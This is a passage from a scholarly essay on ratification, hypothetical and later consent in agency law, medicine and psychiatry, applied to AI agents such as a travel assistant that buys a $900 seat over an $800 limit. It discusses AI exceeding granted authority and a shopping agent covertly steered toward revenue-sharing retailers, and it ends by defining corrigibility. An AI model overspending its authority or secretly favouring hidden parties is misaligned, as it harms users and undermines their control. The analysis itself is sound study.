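A predicted refusal can also end authority that the principal gave. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". Suppose the seat costs $700, well within the limit, but the assistant has just read an email cancelling the interview. The user is in the air and has revoked nothing, but the assistant's authority to buy has probably ended. An agent cannot, however, gain authority by predicting approval if the principal has communicated nothing to support it.

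The rules are stricter when the agent stands to gain. If a human travel agent would earn a secret commission on the seat, section 8.06 requires her to disclose every material fact and get the client's consent. The consent must cover either that particular transaction or a specified type of transaction that one would expect in the ordinary course of the work. A client who said "do whatever you think best" has not consented to the commission.

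A principal sometimes has to honour an act he never approved. Open Casebook describes a gas station owner, Richard, who has forbidden his employee Paul to sell air fresheners but tells a customer that Paul can help her with anything she needs. If Paul then sells her air fresheners, the sale probably binds Richard, because his own words led her to believe that Paul could make it. This rule, called apparent authority, protects outsiders who can't see the principal's private instructions. It would not cover a sale of the gas station itself, because nobody could reasonably believe that a shop attendant may sell that.

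### The conditions of ratification

A principal can adopt an agent's unauthorized act afterwards by ratifying it. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, ratification means affirming another person's earlier act, which then takes effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. For example, if an agent signs a contract without permission on 1 March and the principal ratifies it on 1 April, the contract binds both sides from 1 March.

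Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, writes in *Ratification* that in American cases the person arguing that a principal ratified something is usually an outsider who wants the principal to answer for an agent's wrongdoing. Judge Ikuta (2018) describes one example in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*. In December 2011 Flemming Kristensen received an unwanted text message offering him a loan of up to $5,000. A federal statute forbids automated texts like this one unless the recipient has expressly agreed beforehand. The sender was AC Referral, a firm that found potential borrowers for Click Media. Click Media passed them on to LeadPile, which sold them to payday lenders. Kristensen sued three lenders, LeadPile and Click Media, arguing that they had ratified the texts by accepting the business the texts brought in.

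The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him. Under section 4.03, a person can ratify an act only if whoever did it was acting, or claiming to act, on that person's behalf. AC Referral had never heard of LeadPile or the lenders before the lawsuit, so they could not ratify what it did, however much they profited.

Click Media did have a contract with AC Referral, so the claim against it depended on what it knew. A ratification doesn't bind a principal who was unaware of the material facts, unless she knew she was missing some and ratified anyway. Under section 4.06, a court can also treat her as having taken that risk if she knew enough that a reasonable person would have looked further. In the Restatement's example, a principal knows a chandelier came out of an old building and ratifies its purchase without inspecting it, so she can't complain later that it needs expensive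 rewiring. Kristensen pointed out that Click Media's contract allowed AC Referral to advertise by text. The court answered that text advertising is commonplace, and that knowing about it would not lead a reasonable person to suspect anything illegal.

The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Read literally, this is stricter than the court's own opinion, since the chandelier's owner did not have full knowledge. The difference would matter to a traveller who gets the message "Your flight is booked!", notices a $900 charge on the card and asks nothing. The traveller may not have ratified the overspend under the jury instruction, but under section 4.06 the charge looks like a good reason to ask.

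The principal's approval must also be directed at the act in question. DeMott discusses *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The Colorado Court of Appeals refused to treat ratification as established, because nothing the client had signed indicated that accepting the fund's money would approve what his lawyer had done.

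Section 4.07 prevents a principal from ratifying only the parts of a transaction she likes. Otherwise, the other party might end up with a contract on terms he never accepted. The rule also covers how the agent got the deal. If a human assistant had obtained the $900 seat by telling the airline that the traveller was a student, a traveller who ratified the purchase would also be answerable for the lie.

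US and English law differ on when a principal must have legal capacity for her ratification to be valid. In the United States, she must have existed when the agent acted, but she needs capacity only when she ratifies. English law requires capacity at both times. DeMott thinks the English rule can be unfair to someone who recovers from an incapacitating illness and wants to keep a good bargain that an agent made for her during it, since the other party had already committed himself.

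### Backdating and the other party

Backdated ratification gives the principal an advantage that DeMott compares to a financial option. Suppose an agent agrees, without authority, to buy a painting for $10,000. The principal finds out a month later. If the painting is now worth $15,000, she can ratify the purchase and take the gain. If it is worth $6,000, she can disown the purchase. The seller thought he had a deal and may have turned other buyers away.

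Section 4.05 limits this advantage. Ratification comes too late if circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to the other party, or if he has already shown that he wants to withdraw. English law does not let the other party withdraw in this way, because ratification takes effect from the date of the original agreement, before his withdrawal. German law lets him demand an answer and treats the principal as having refused if she does not reply within two weeks. Belgian law sets no time limit. An early version of a set of model European contract rules proposed the opposite of the German rule, so that a principal who failed to answer would have ratified, but a later version dropped this.

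These time limits are there to protect outsiders and have little to do with whether the principal consents. DeMott sees two aims in the doctrine, respecting the principal's consent and treating outsiders fairly, and she argues that the fairness rules openly limit the principal's freedom to choose when to decide. Chwang doesn't have to consider outsiders when he defends later consent, because his cases mostly involve only the person who acted and the person affected.

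### Silence and kept benefits

A principal does not ratify an act merely by learning all the facts and saying nothing. But silence can count as ratification if the parties' earlier dealings give it that meaning. If a principal has always told a supplier promptly when she rejects an order, the supplier can reasonably take a month of silence as acceptance. And if the other party has relied to his detriment on what looked like ratification, section 4.08 may stop the principal from denying that she ratified.

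Keeping the benefit of the act is stronger evidence of ratification. Under *Section 2310* of the California Civil Code, a person can ratify an act by accepting or retaining its benefit "with notice thereof", provided that spoken authority would have been enough for the act. A traveller who reads about the overspend and then takes the flight has probably ratified the purchase as far as the airline is concerned, but one who boards without having seen the price lacks the necessary notice. DeMott adds that keeping the benefit is not evidence of ratification if the principal had a separate right to it, as the injured client did to the bar's money. South African courts are especially cautious and find ratification only if no other reading of the principal's conduct is reasonable.

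### Why an agent cannot count on ratification

An agent who exceeds her authority breaches a duty as soon as she does so, even by honest mistake. The principal can decide whether to forgive the breach with hindsight and purely in his own interest. An agent who buys the $10,000 painting in the hope of ratification therefore bears the risk of a loss, while the principal can choose to take any gain.

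Ratification normally releases the agent from the principal's claims and restores her right to be paid, but section 4.02 makes an exception when the principal ratifies only to avoid a loss. In DeMott's illustration, based on a 1907 California case about a vinegar and pickle company, an agent lends out the principal's money without authority. The borrower becomes insolvent, and the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what he can. Filing the claim ratifies the loan, but he can still sue the agent for the rest.

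The same distinction helps with the traveller who says "fine" and uses the $900 seat. Chwang's test for later consent was whether the person gives up any claim to compensation. In law, the answer can differ between the airline and the assistant. The traveller might be bound to pay the airline and still be entitled to recover $100 from a human assistant, arguing that flying was the only way to avoid wasting the whole fare. French and Belgian law go further and allow a principal to ratify while expressly reserving claims against the agent.

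### Managing another person's affairs in German law

Common law systems are reluctant to give legal effect to what someone does for another person with no instructions at all. There are narrow exceptions, such as agency of necessity, which doesn't depend on the principal's consent (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Civil law countries have a general rule for acting without instructions. Germany's is in sections 677 to 687 of its Civil Code, under the title *Agency without specific authorisation*.

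Suppose a woman is on holiday and her neighbour sees water running from under her front door. Nobody has asked him to look after the house. He shuts off the water and pays a plumber €400 to mend the pipe. Under section 677, he has to manage the matter as her interests require, in view of her "real or presumed will". He should call the plumber she trusts if he knows who that is, but if he knows nothing about her preferences, he has to go by what she would presumably want.

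Under section 681 he must also tell her as soon as he can and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for her decision. He can stop the flood based on his guess about what she would want, but he must wait for her answer before having the bathroom retiled.

Section 683 entitles him to his €400 if stepping in matched her interest and her real or presumed will. The test concerns his decision to step in, so he should be able to recover the money even if the floor is ruined anyway. If stepping in failed the test, section 684 requires her only to hand over whatever she gained, which might be much less than €400. But if she ratifies what he did, he can claim his expenses as if it had met the test.

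All three standards apply here. The neighbour follows the woman's presumed will while she is out of reach, and her actual decision once he can reach her. If he guesses wrong, her later approval makes up for it, but he bears the cost if she withholds it. This answers Van De Veer's worry about backdated consent fairly well, because ratification here settles which of them pays and need not show that the neighbour was right to go in.

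A refusal weighs heavily. If the woman had told her neighbour never to let workmen into the house, and he should have realised that this covered the plumber, section 678 makes him pay for any damage that results, however careful he was. Under section 680, someone trying to avert danger to the other person answers only for deliberate harm and gross negligence, so German law is lenient with clumsy rescuers. Section 679 allows a helper to disregard the owner's wishes altogether if she would otherwise fail to perform in time a legal duty of public importance, such as securing a wall that is about to fall into the street. (Doctors who treat unconscious patients work under rules of their own.)

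The provisions don't define "presumed will", so they leave open the condition that Enoch says every appeal to hypothetical consent must state. The woman's presumed will could be what she herself would have said, even if her views on plumbers are unusual, or what a sensible homeowner would say. The wording favours the first reading, since it mentions her interests separately from her will. It is also unclear how much counts as danger. If a traveller's flight is cancelled and a friend who can't reach her buys her the last $900 seat, the friend would have to argue that losing a seat qualifies.

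### What carries over to AI agents

Wu (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that under the Restatement, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it, because a program has no legal capacity to hold rights or owe obligations. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, says that software cannot form an agreement, hold property or lose a licence. Developers can program it to act dutifully, but that doesn't give it a legal duty. The definition of agency also requires the agent to consent to the relationship, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that software doesn't agree to be under anyone's control.

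Noam Kolt's 2025 draft of *Governing AI Agents* reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents at common law, though some disagree. Chopra and White have suggested treating them as "constructive agents". Bellia, by contrast, argues that a relationship in which bots had actual authority would be unrecognizable as one of principal and agent, and Bayern thinks agency law "needlessly complicates" the law's response when algorithms act unexpectedly. Kolt mentions a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law strengthens as systems become more autonomous.

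Ratification by definition concerns an act by someone else, which leads to an odd result if software is only an instrument. If the travel assistant is a tool, the $900 purchase may be the user's own act, like an order placed through a browser that filled in the wrong quantity. The user might owe the money at once, and saying "fine" on landing would add nothing. Ratification has a role only if another person exceeded the authority the user gave, and the obvious candidate is the company that provides the assistant.

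*Agents Aren't Agents* concludes by elimination that the only plausible arrangement is for the provider to be the agent and take full responsibility for what the AI does. But who the provider works for depends on the product. If a traveller asks an airline's own AI to book a flight under $300, the AI acts for the airline at most, and the traveller is the customer on the other side of the deal.

Wu also treats the provider as the party that can have authority and exceed it, and he applies this to a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shops for its users. Amazon had revoked Perplexity's permission to enter its site. In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that users' consent could not replace Amazon's. In August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because, in its view, the user was accessing Amazon's computers with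 the assistant's help. The assistant ran in a browser on the user's own machine, and the court left open what would happen if the provider ran it remotely. Wu would instead ask whose task the assistant was carrying out. If it was the user's, he argues, the provider should presumptively share the user's right of access until it uses that access for its own purposes. His proposal concerns the federal anti-hacking statute and doesn't settle whether a user must pay for a purchase that broke a spending limit.

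Desai and Riedl avoid the question of legal status by treating agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent and goals they should meet. Interfaces between programs can help by restricting which actions an AI can take. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has neglected the duty of loyalty, and they want developers to include it when they train models to follow people's values. Actual authority seems especially suited to this approach, because one can ask whether a $900 purchase was a reasonable reading of "under $800" without deciding whether software has beliefs. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that implied authority might arise when a user has repeatedly let an AI do a certain kind of task without stepping in. This seems right only if the user knew about those tasks, since the Restatement's comment is about acts that the principal knew of.

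Apparent authority could become less important. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that would let a seller check automatically whether a user has authorized an AI to make a purchase. The seller would then no longer have to judge from appearances, as Richard's customer had to.

Ratification and the German rule are harder to apply to AI because they rely on the agent having something to lose. The neighbour has a reason to guess carefully and to telephone first, because he loses money if he guesses wrong, but software has no money to lose. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will control systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. If developers let an AI act first and seek approval later, the user or the seller bears the loss when approval doesn't come,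 unless the provider covers it.

LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* raises a different objection, using the example of an AI that buys shares without permission. Nobody knows whether the purchase is binding until the principal accepts or rejects it, and a company with many such purchases would be constantly unsure which ones bound it. The article would therefore attribute an AI's acts to the principal whenever they fall within the authorized objective and "commercially sensible limits". This helps sellers, but it makes the user bear the loss when the AI guesses wrong, and the user may have set a limit precisely because a sensible trader would have gone over it.

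The scholars disagree most about loyalty. A human agent owes loyalty to one principal at a time unless everyone involved agrees otherwise. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI always follows rules from several sources, including the company that trained it and the company that runs it. It adds that an AI that obeyed only its user would carry out illegal or harmful commands, and concludes that applying agency law to AI would mislead people. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) agrees that current agency law can't deal with these hidden parties, but wants to rework its tools instead of abandoning them.

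The rule that ratification must be informed shows what such reworking might look like. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a developer that uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers who share revenue with the developer. If the travel assistant passed over an $820 seat on another airline because of a similar arrangement, a user who said "fine" to the $900 seat would not know a material fact. If a human travel agent had done this, the user's approval would probably not count as ratification, and the agent would have needed consent to the arrangement before booking anything.

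## Medical rules and clinical studies on patients who could not consent beforehand

Surgeons sometimes find something that neither they nor the patient expected, and they have to decide whether to treat it while the patient is still under anaesthetic. Doctors in emergency rooms treat unconscious people they have never met. Courts have developed rules for these situations over more than a century, and researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind them, such as that relatives know what a patient would want.

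The normal rule in medicine is informed consent, a demanding form of prior approval. As the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) describes it, the doctor must first tell the patient enough to weigh the risks and benefits of the proposed treatment and its alternatives. The patient must be capable of deciding, and must then agree. A doctor who treats someone without any consent commits battery, the legal wrong of touching a person without permission, even if the treatment works.

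### Operations that go beyond what the patient agreed to

Anna Mohr went to Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St Paul, Minnesota, about her right ear. He found a polyp and signs of diseased bone, and she agreed to an operation on that ear. Once she was unconscious, he examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time. He found it was in worse condition than the right, which was healthier than he had expected, so he operated on the left ear instead. The operation was skilful, but Mohr said it had badly damaged her hearing, and she sued.

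In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Justice Brown held for the Minnesota Supreme Court that a patient who agrees to an operation authorizes the surgeon "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". The surgeon, Williams, argued that another doctor, who was there at Mohr's request, had looked at her left ear and raised no objection. Brown found no sign that this doctor had authority to agree to a change of plan, since Mohr had wanted him there to calm her nerves. Williams also argued that he had acted in good faith. Brown thought this was no defence to a civil claim for battery, but that a jury should consider it, along with the benefit of the operation, when setting damages.

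A good result can therefore reduce what a surgeon owes without making the operation permissible. The first jury had awarded Mohr $14,322.50, which the trial judge considered excessive, and a second jury awarded $3,500. The trial judge then ruled for Williams, apparently because he thought the left ear had needed immediate treatment. On the second appeal, Lewis (1906) reversed that ruling in *Mohr v. Williams* because the evidence did not conclusively show an emergency. Williams had noticed an obstruction in the left ear at the first examination and left it untreated for nearly three weeks, so treatment could probably have waited a few more hours until Mohr woke up.

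Half a century later, the Supreme Court of North Carolina gave surgeons more discretion. Phoebe Kennedy had agreed to have her appendix removed. Her surgeon, Fountain Parrott, found enlarged cysts on her ovaries during the operation and punctured them. She later developed phlebitis (inflammation of a vein) in her leg. She sued, arguing among other things that she had not authorized him to puncture the cysts.

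Barnhill (1956), in *Kennedy v. Parrott*, explains why the court thought the old rule had become unrealistic. When judges first developed it, surgeons operated in patients' homes on people who were awake and could answer questions. With anaesthesia, surgeons could no longer question patients during an operation, but they could wait until they had opened the body to finish diagnosing an internal complaint. Patients and surgeons know this beforehand, so Barnhill reads consent to major internal surgery as general unless there is proof to the contrary. The surgeon may treat any diseased condition in the area of the original incision if good surgical practice requires it, provided the patient can't consent at the time and nobody with authority to consent for her is immediately available.

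Brown had also allowed surgeons to extend an authorized operation, but only if they discovered during it a condition that would endanger the patient's life or health. Parrott might have passed that test, since the cysts were potentially dangerous. Williams could not rely on it because he found the disease by examining the other ear and never began the operation Mohr had agreed to.

Barnhill presents the general consent as something Kennedy actually gave. This is plausible if patients understand that surgeons deal with what they find. But Kennedy may never have thought about her ovaries, in which case the court was deciding what a sensible patient would have wanted. The difference would matter more if the extra surgery were more serious. Read literally, Barnhill's rule would let a surgeon remove an ovary during an appendectomy if good practice required it. A patient who hoped to have children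 would not expect her consent to cover this, and she could rule it out in advance only if she thought of it.

### The emergency exception and a refusal card

In June 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, after a head-on collision that had killed her husband. She was unconscious and bleeding heavily. A nurse found a signed card in her purse. The card said in French that she was a Jehovah's Witness, that she wanted no blood "under any circumstances", and that she fully realised what this meant. It also listed the substitutes she would accept.

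David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew about the card. When Malette's condition worsened, he gave her transfusions anyway. Her daughter arrived about three hours after he had started and told him to stop, but he carried on. Malette recovered and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and conscientiously and might well have saved her life, but awarded her $20,000 for battery. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award.

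Without the card, Shulman would have been entitled to give her blood. The court quotes a leading textbook on when a doctor may treat someone in an emergency without consent. The patient must be unable to decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her can be available. Waiting for consent must appear to risk death or serious injury. Finally, it must be true that a reasonable person would consent in the circumstances and that this patient probably would too.

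The last condition is a version of hypothetical consent. It supplies the detail that Enoch said was missing by referring first to a reasonable person and then to this particular patient. The Ontario court thinks it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act without consent than to say, as courts often have, that an unconscious patient gives "implied consent". This seems right, since the patient has not agreed to anything.

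Because of the card, Shulman could no longer believe that Malette would have agreed. He argued that she might have left her faith since signing it, signed under pressure from her family, or not understood the risks. He also argued that she might have changed her mind if she had been awake and a doctor had told her she was about to die. The court accepted that real evidence of this kind would have allowed him to treat her as an ordinary emergency patient, but he had none. Without it, the possibility that she would now decide differently was not enough to override the card.

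Shulman's best argument was that a refusal, like a consent, should be informed, and that he had no chance to advise Malette. The court did not decide whether the law generally requires informed refusal. It said she had written the card for exactly the situation in which nobody could advise her, so the lack of advice could not invalidate it.

Malette resembles Enoch's Christian Scientist, except that she had made her decision known. The court stressed how firm her beliefs were, which fits his idea that deep commitments deserve special weight. But it also held that competent adults may refuse treatment for reasons that most people find foolish. On that principle, a clear card from someone with a fear of needles should bind the doctor too, even though Enoch thinks the doctor may treat a needle-phobic patient who has said nothing. (The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and did not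 discuss needles.)

### Substituted judgement and best interests

An emergency room doctor often has no time to find out what a patient values. When a patient has been in a coma for weeks, there is time to ask the family, and the law has to set a standard for how they decide. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) describes the two main standards in a review of the literature. Under substituted judgement, the decision-maker tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the best interests standard, the decision-maker chooses what would most promote the patient's well-being.

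Suppose a comatose woman needs dialysis, which would probably give her another year of life in and out of hospital. If she had often said she would hate to live like that, substituted judgement may favour letting her die, even if her doctors think the extra year would be worth having. The best interests standard often has no medically superior option to select, because the choice depends on how the patient would weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

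*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026), a paper on decisions for children, points out that substituted judgement combines a factual question with a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she could, and the claim is that others ought to follow that decision. Studies can test how well people answer the factual question, but they cannot show that the moral claim is true.

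In most of these studies, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a competent person and ask which treatments she would want. They then ask her surrogate, usually a relative or someone she has chosen, to predict her answers. In one scenario, she is in a coma after a stroke, cannot breathe without a machine and is unlikely to wake up. The researchers ask whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

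*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted correctly 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and families who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than families who had not. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that the review's 95 percent confidence interval for overall accuracy ran from 63 to 72 percent. It also reports that accuracy was 79 percent for decisions about the patient's current health and lowest, at 58 percent, for scenarios involving dementia, in which families often have to decide.

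One reason may be that people assume their relatives are like them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and to predict what their partners would decide. Participants' predictions were much like the decisions they made for themselves.

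These figures come from questionnaires and may overstate how well surrogates do in real cases, where they have to follow complicated medical facts while frightened or grieving. The patients' own answers are also an imperfect standard. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Written instructions have the same problem, since someone who signed a form five years ago may no longer agree with it.

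The same article says that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, which is too harsh, because 68 percent accuracy is better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. But predicting the most common answer for everyone can also beat a coin toss. In one national survey of 1,311 American adults, 75 percent said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so a stranger who predicted "no" every time would have been right about three quarters of them.

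### Predicting a patient's choice from other people's

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a simple rule based on what Americans in general say they want. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance that she will recover the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. They applied it to scenarios from earlier studies of surrogates' predictions, using those that gave enough information. The rule was right 78.5 percent of the time, and the surrogates 78.4 percent in the same scenarios.

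Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier, with familiar situations such as a coma. Many scenarios also gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers had to treat a word like "unlikely" as a prediction of refusal. Even so, a rule that used no information about the individual patient was as accurate as her family. Families may still know about a patient's unusual wishes while misjudging her ordinary ones. If so, the rule and the family would make different mistakes, and using both could help.

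Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a more detailed version, the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use large surveys of which treatments people want and how their answers vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion. From these it would estimate what a particular patient would want, and her family and doctors could consider the estimate.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working version that used machine learning. Using data from a survey of ageing in Switzerland, the researchers predicted whether each of 1,811 people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information a hospital would probably have on record, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and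 accuracy reached 70.6 percent. Comparing the models with these partners gives better evidence than comparing them with the 68 percent from the 2006 review, because the partners and the models were predicting the same people's answers to the same question. However, the study tested only one question, and all the participants were able to answer it themselves.

Many critics object to using group data at all. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) gives as the reason that decisions about a patient should follow her own values, which correlations with race, age or income do not express. Suppose that 90 percent of people like her would refuse antibiotics. A doctor who withholds them on that basis may well be doing what she would have wanted, but has learned nothing about why she would have wanted it. This objection is close to Enoch's concern with nonalienation.

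Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to meet this objection by proposing to train a general language model further on material by or about the patient, so that it would predict her choices from her own record. Nobody has yet fully built and tested this design, but two studies have tested whether a language model can work out preferences from a person's earlier choices.

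In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 choices between pairs of cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, cost and limits on health. Given a patient's answers to 28 questions, the model predicted the answers to 20 more with 70.5 percent accuracy. With only five earlier answers, its accuracy was 53 percent, barely better than guessing. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) used a similar method for kidney disease and reported 75.5 percent accuracy with one earlier answer and 78.2 percent with three.

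However, the patients in both studies were synthetic. The researchers generated the patients' answers from data on real people's choices, and in the kidney study they used a statistical model that based the probability of each choice on the patient's preferences. GPT-4 was therefore detecting patterns that the researchers' own methods had produced. Real patients have reasons that such a model leaves out, and few will have answered 28 questions about treatment before an accident. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the figures are weak evidence of what current systems could do.

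Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Some critics object that a model's predictions can change with the wording or politeness of the question. Earp and colleagues agree that this needs testing, but note that wording affects human surrogates too. Other critics doubt that a language model can understand a patient's reasons as well as someone who has shared her life. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understand" means, and that patients do not always form their preferences by reasoning. Critics also worry about privacy, and about whether a person's social media posts represent her accurately.

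The hardest problem is checking whether a prediction of a patient's choice was right. The patient cannot confirm it while she is incapacitated, and if she dies she never will. If she is treated and recovers, she may say that the doctors made the right choice, but Earp and colleagues point out that she might have answered differently before she fell ill, and that the illness may have changed her. Sun's surgical patient, who loves the nose he had refused, shows how much the two answers can differ. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions from earlier data with what these patients say shortly before they lose it and again if they recover. This would be much better than giving healthy people a questionnaire, but it would still leave out everyone who never recovers.

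Families may value other things above a predictor's accuracy. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor but wanted surrogates to control how it was used. The other five would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests, which even a perfect prediction of the patient's choice would not have settled. Some also feared that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) adds that a prediction that doesn't account for the setting, the timing or the patient's relationships may be no use to doctors who must quickly decide how to treat a severe brain injury.

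Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from Ballantyne and Style that avoids much of this. A predictor could draft a person's advance instructions while she is still well, and she could then correct and approve them. Her approval would turn the model's guess into actual prior approval. She would have to read the draft carefully, since signing forty predicted answers without looking is only weak approval. The method also helps only people who get round to it, and many never write any instructions.

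### Deferred consent in emergency trials

To find out which emergency treatments work, doctors need to study some patients who cannot consent, such as those whose hearts have just stopped. Some countries allow researchers to enrol such patients first and ask them or their families later, which is called deferred consent. By then, the patient has usually received the treatment. A patient who agrees ratifies her enrolment and gives prior approval to what comes next, such as further tests and the use of her data. If she refuses, she can leave the trial, but she cannot undo the treatment.

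*Research Participants' Opinions of Delayed Consent for a Randomised Controlled Trial of Glucose Control in Intensive Care* (Potter and colleagues, 2013) surveyed survivors of a large trial of blood sugar control. The great majority said that they would have consented if asked beforehand. This is reassuring about how survivors feel, but it is weaker evidence about hypothetical consent, because they answered after living through the trial.

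A trial can also have a high acceptance rate even though many of its patients never accepted. In a hypothetical trial of 100 patients, 25 die before anyone can ask them about their enrolment, researchers never reach another 15, and 54 of the remaining 60 agree. The acceptance rate is 90 percent among those who were asked, but only 54 of the 100 patients approved of their enrolment. The 40 who gave no answer did not refuse, and some would surely have agreed, but we cannot infer how many from the 90 percent rate.

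Leaving out the data of people who never consented can distort the medical results too. Suppose a trial gives a new drug to 100 patients and standard care to another 100, and 30 die in each group, so the drug does not lower the death rate. But the drug causes early deaths, so 20 of the 30 in its group die before anyone can ask for consent, compared with 5 in the other group. If the researchers drop those patients, they will count 10 deaths among 80 people on the drug and 25 among 95 on standard care. The drug will seem to have cut the death rate from 26 percent to under 13 percent.

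*Inability to Obtain Deferred Consent Due to Early Death in Emergency Research* (Jansen et al., 2010) uses an intensive care trial to discuss patients who die before deferred consent can be obtained, and warns that excluding them can undermine a trial's validity. The usual remedy is to keep their data. Because these patients never consented, using their data needs another justification, such as an ethics committee's approval or the value of the research to later patients. Excluding patients who refuse consent can also undermine validity if they are more likely to have done badly, but keeping their data against an express refusal is much harder to justify.

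### Later views of involuntary psychiatric admission

Psychiatry provides a more direct test of later consent, because many involuntary patients object when they are admitted. The psychiatrist Alan Stone defended some commitments on the theory that patients will be grateful once they have recovered, which he called the "thank you" theory. Researchers have since asked patients whether they were grateful.

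For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), Gardner and colleagues interviewed more than 400 voluntary and involuntary American psychiatric patients shortly after admission, and reinterviewed about six in ten a month or two after discharge. About half of those who had at first denied needing hospitalization now said they had needed it, while very few changed their minds in the other direction. But patients who had felt coerced still felt they had been, and did not seem grateful even when they had come to think the admission was necessary.

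A patient who later agrees that she needed treatment is judging how ill she was at the time. That does not meet Chwang's test for later consent, because she can think that she was seriously ill and still mind how the hospital treated her. Researchers who survey patients only on whether admission was necessary will therefore overstate how many have ratified it.

In *Patients' Views and Readmissions 1 Year After Involuntary Hospitalisation*, Priebe and colleagues (2009) interviewed nearly 800 patients in England in the first week after admission, but could reach only about half of them a year later. Of those they reached, 40 percent thought the original admission had been justified.

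Because the researchers lost half of the original group, the true figure for that group could be anywhere from about 20 percent, if everyone they lost thought the admission was unjustified, to about 70 percent, if all of them thought it was justified. Neither extreme is likely, but it is hard to guess whether the reported figure is too high or too low. It would be too high if people who are angry with the hospital avoid its researchers, and too low if people who have recovered and gone back to work are hard to find. Many eligible patients had also never taken part in the first interview.

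A larger study with better follow-up, *Patients' Views of Involuntary Hospital Admission After 1 and 3 Months* (Priebe and colleagues, 2010), found more approval. It began with more than 2,300 patients in 11 European countries and included interviews with about 70 percent of them after three months. The share who thought their admission had been right ranged from 46 to 86 percent across countries. Laws, hospitals and the kinds of patients admitted differ between countries, so the study cannot show how much of this variation comes from better decisions about whom to admit.

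None of these studies can show what the same patients would have thought if they had stayed at home. Some would have recovered anyway and been glad they were not detained. The interviews therefore don't provide the evidence needed to apply the stronger test that Harman left open. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone also doesn't know which group that patient will join.

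## Mathematical models of when an AI should wait for permission

An AI that buys a $900 seat without asking is partly betting on what the user will think later, as is a doctor who admits an unwilling patient. Researchers have used decision theory and game theory to work out when an AI pursuing some objective would wait for a person's answer. In most of their models, approval is information about which outcomes are good. This makes the three standards easy to compare but leaves out some of the reasons people care about consent.

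### The corrigibility problem

Much of this work starts from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The system must tolerate their attempts to change it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

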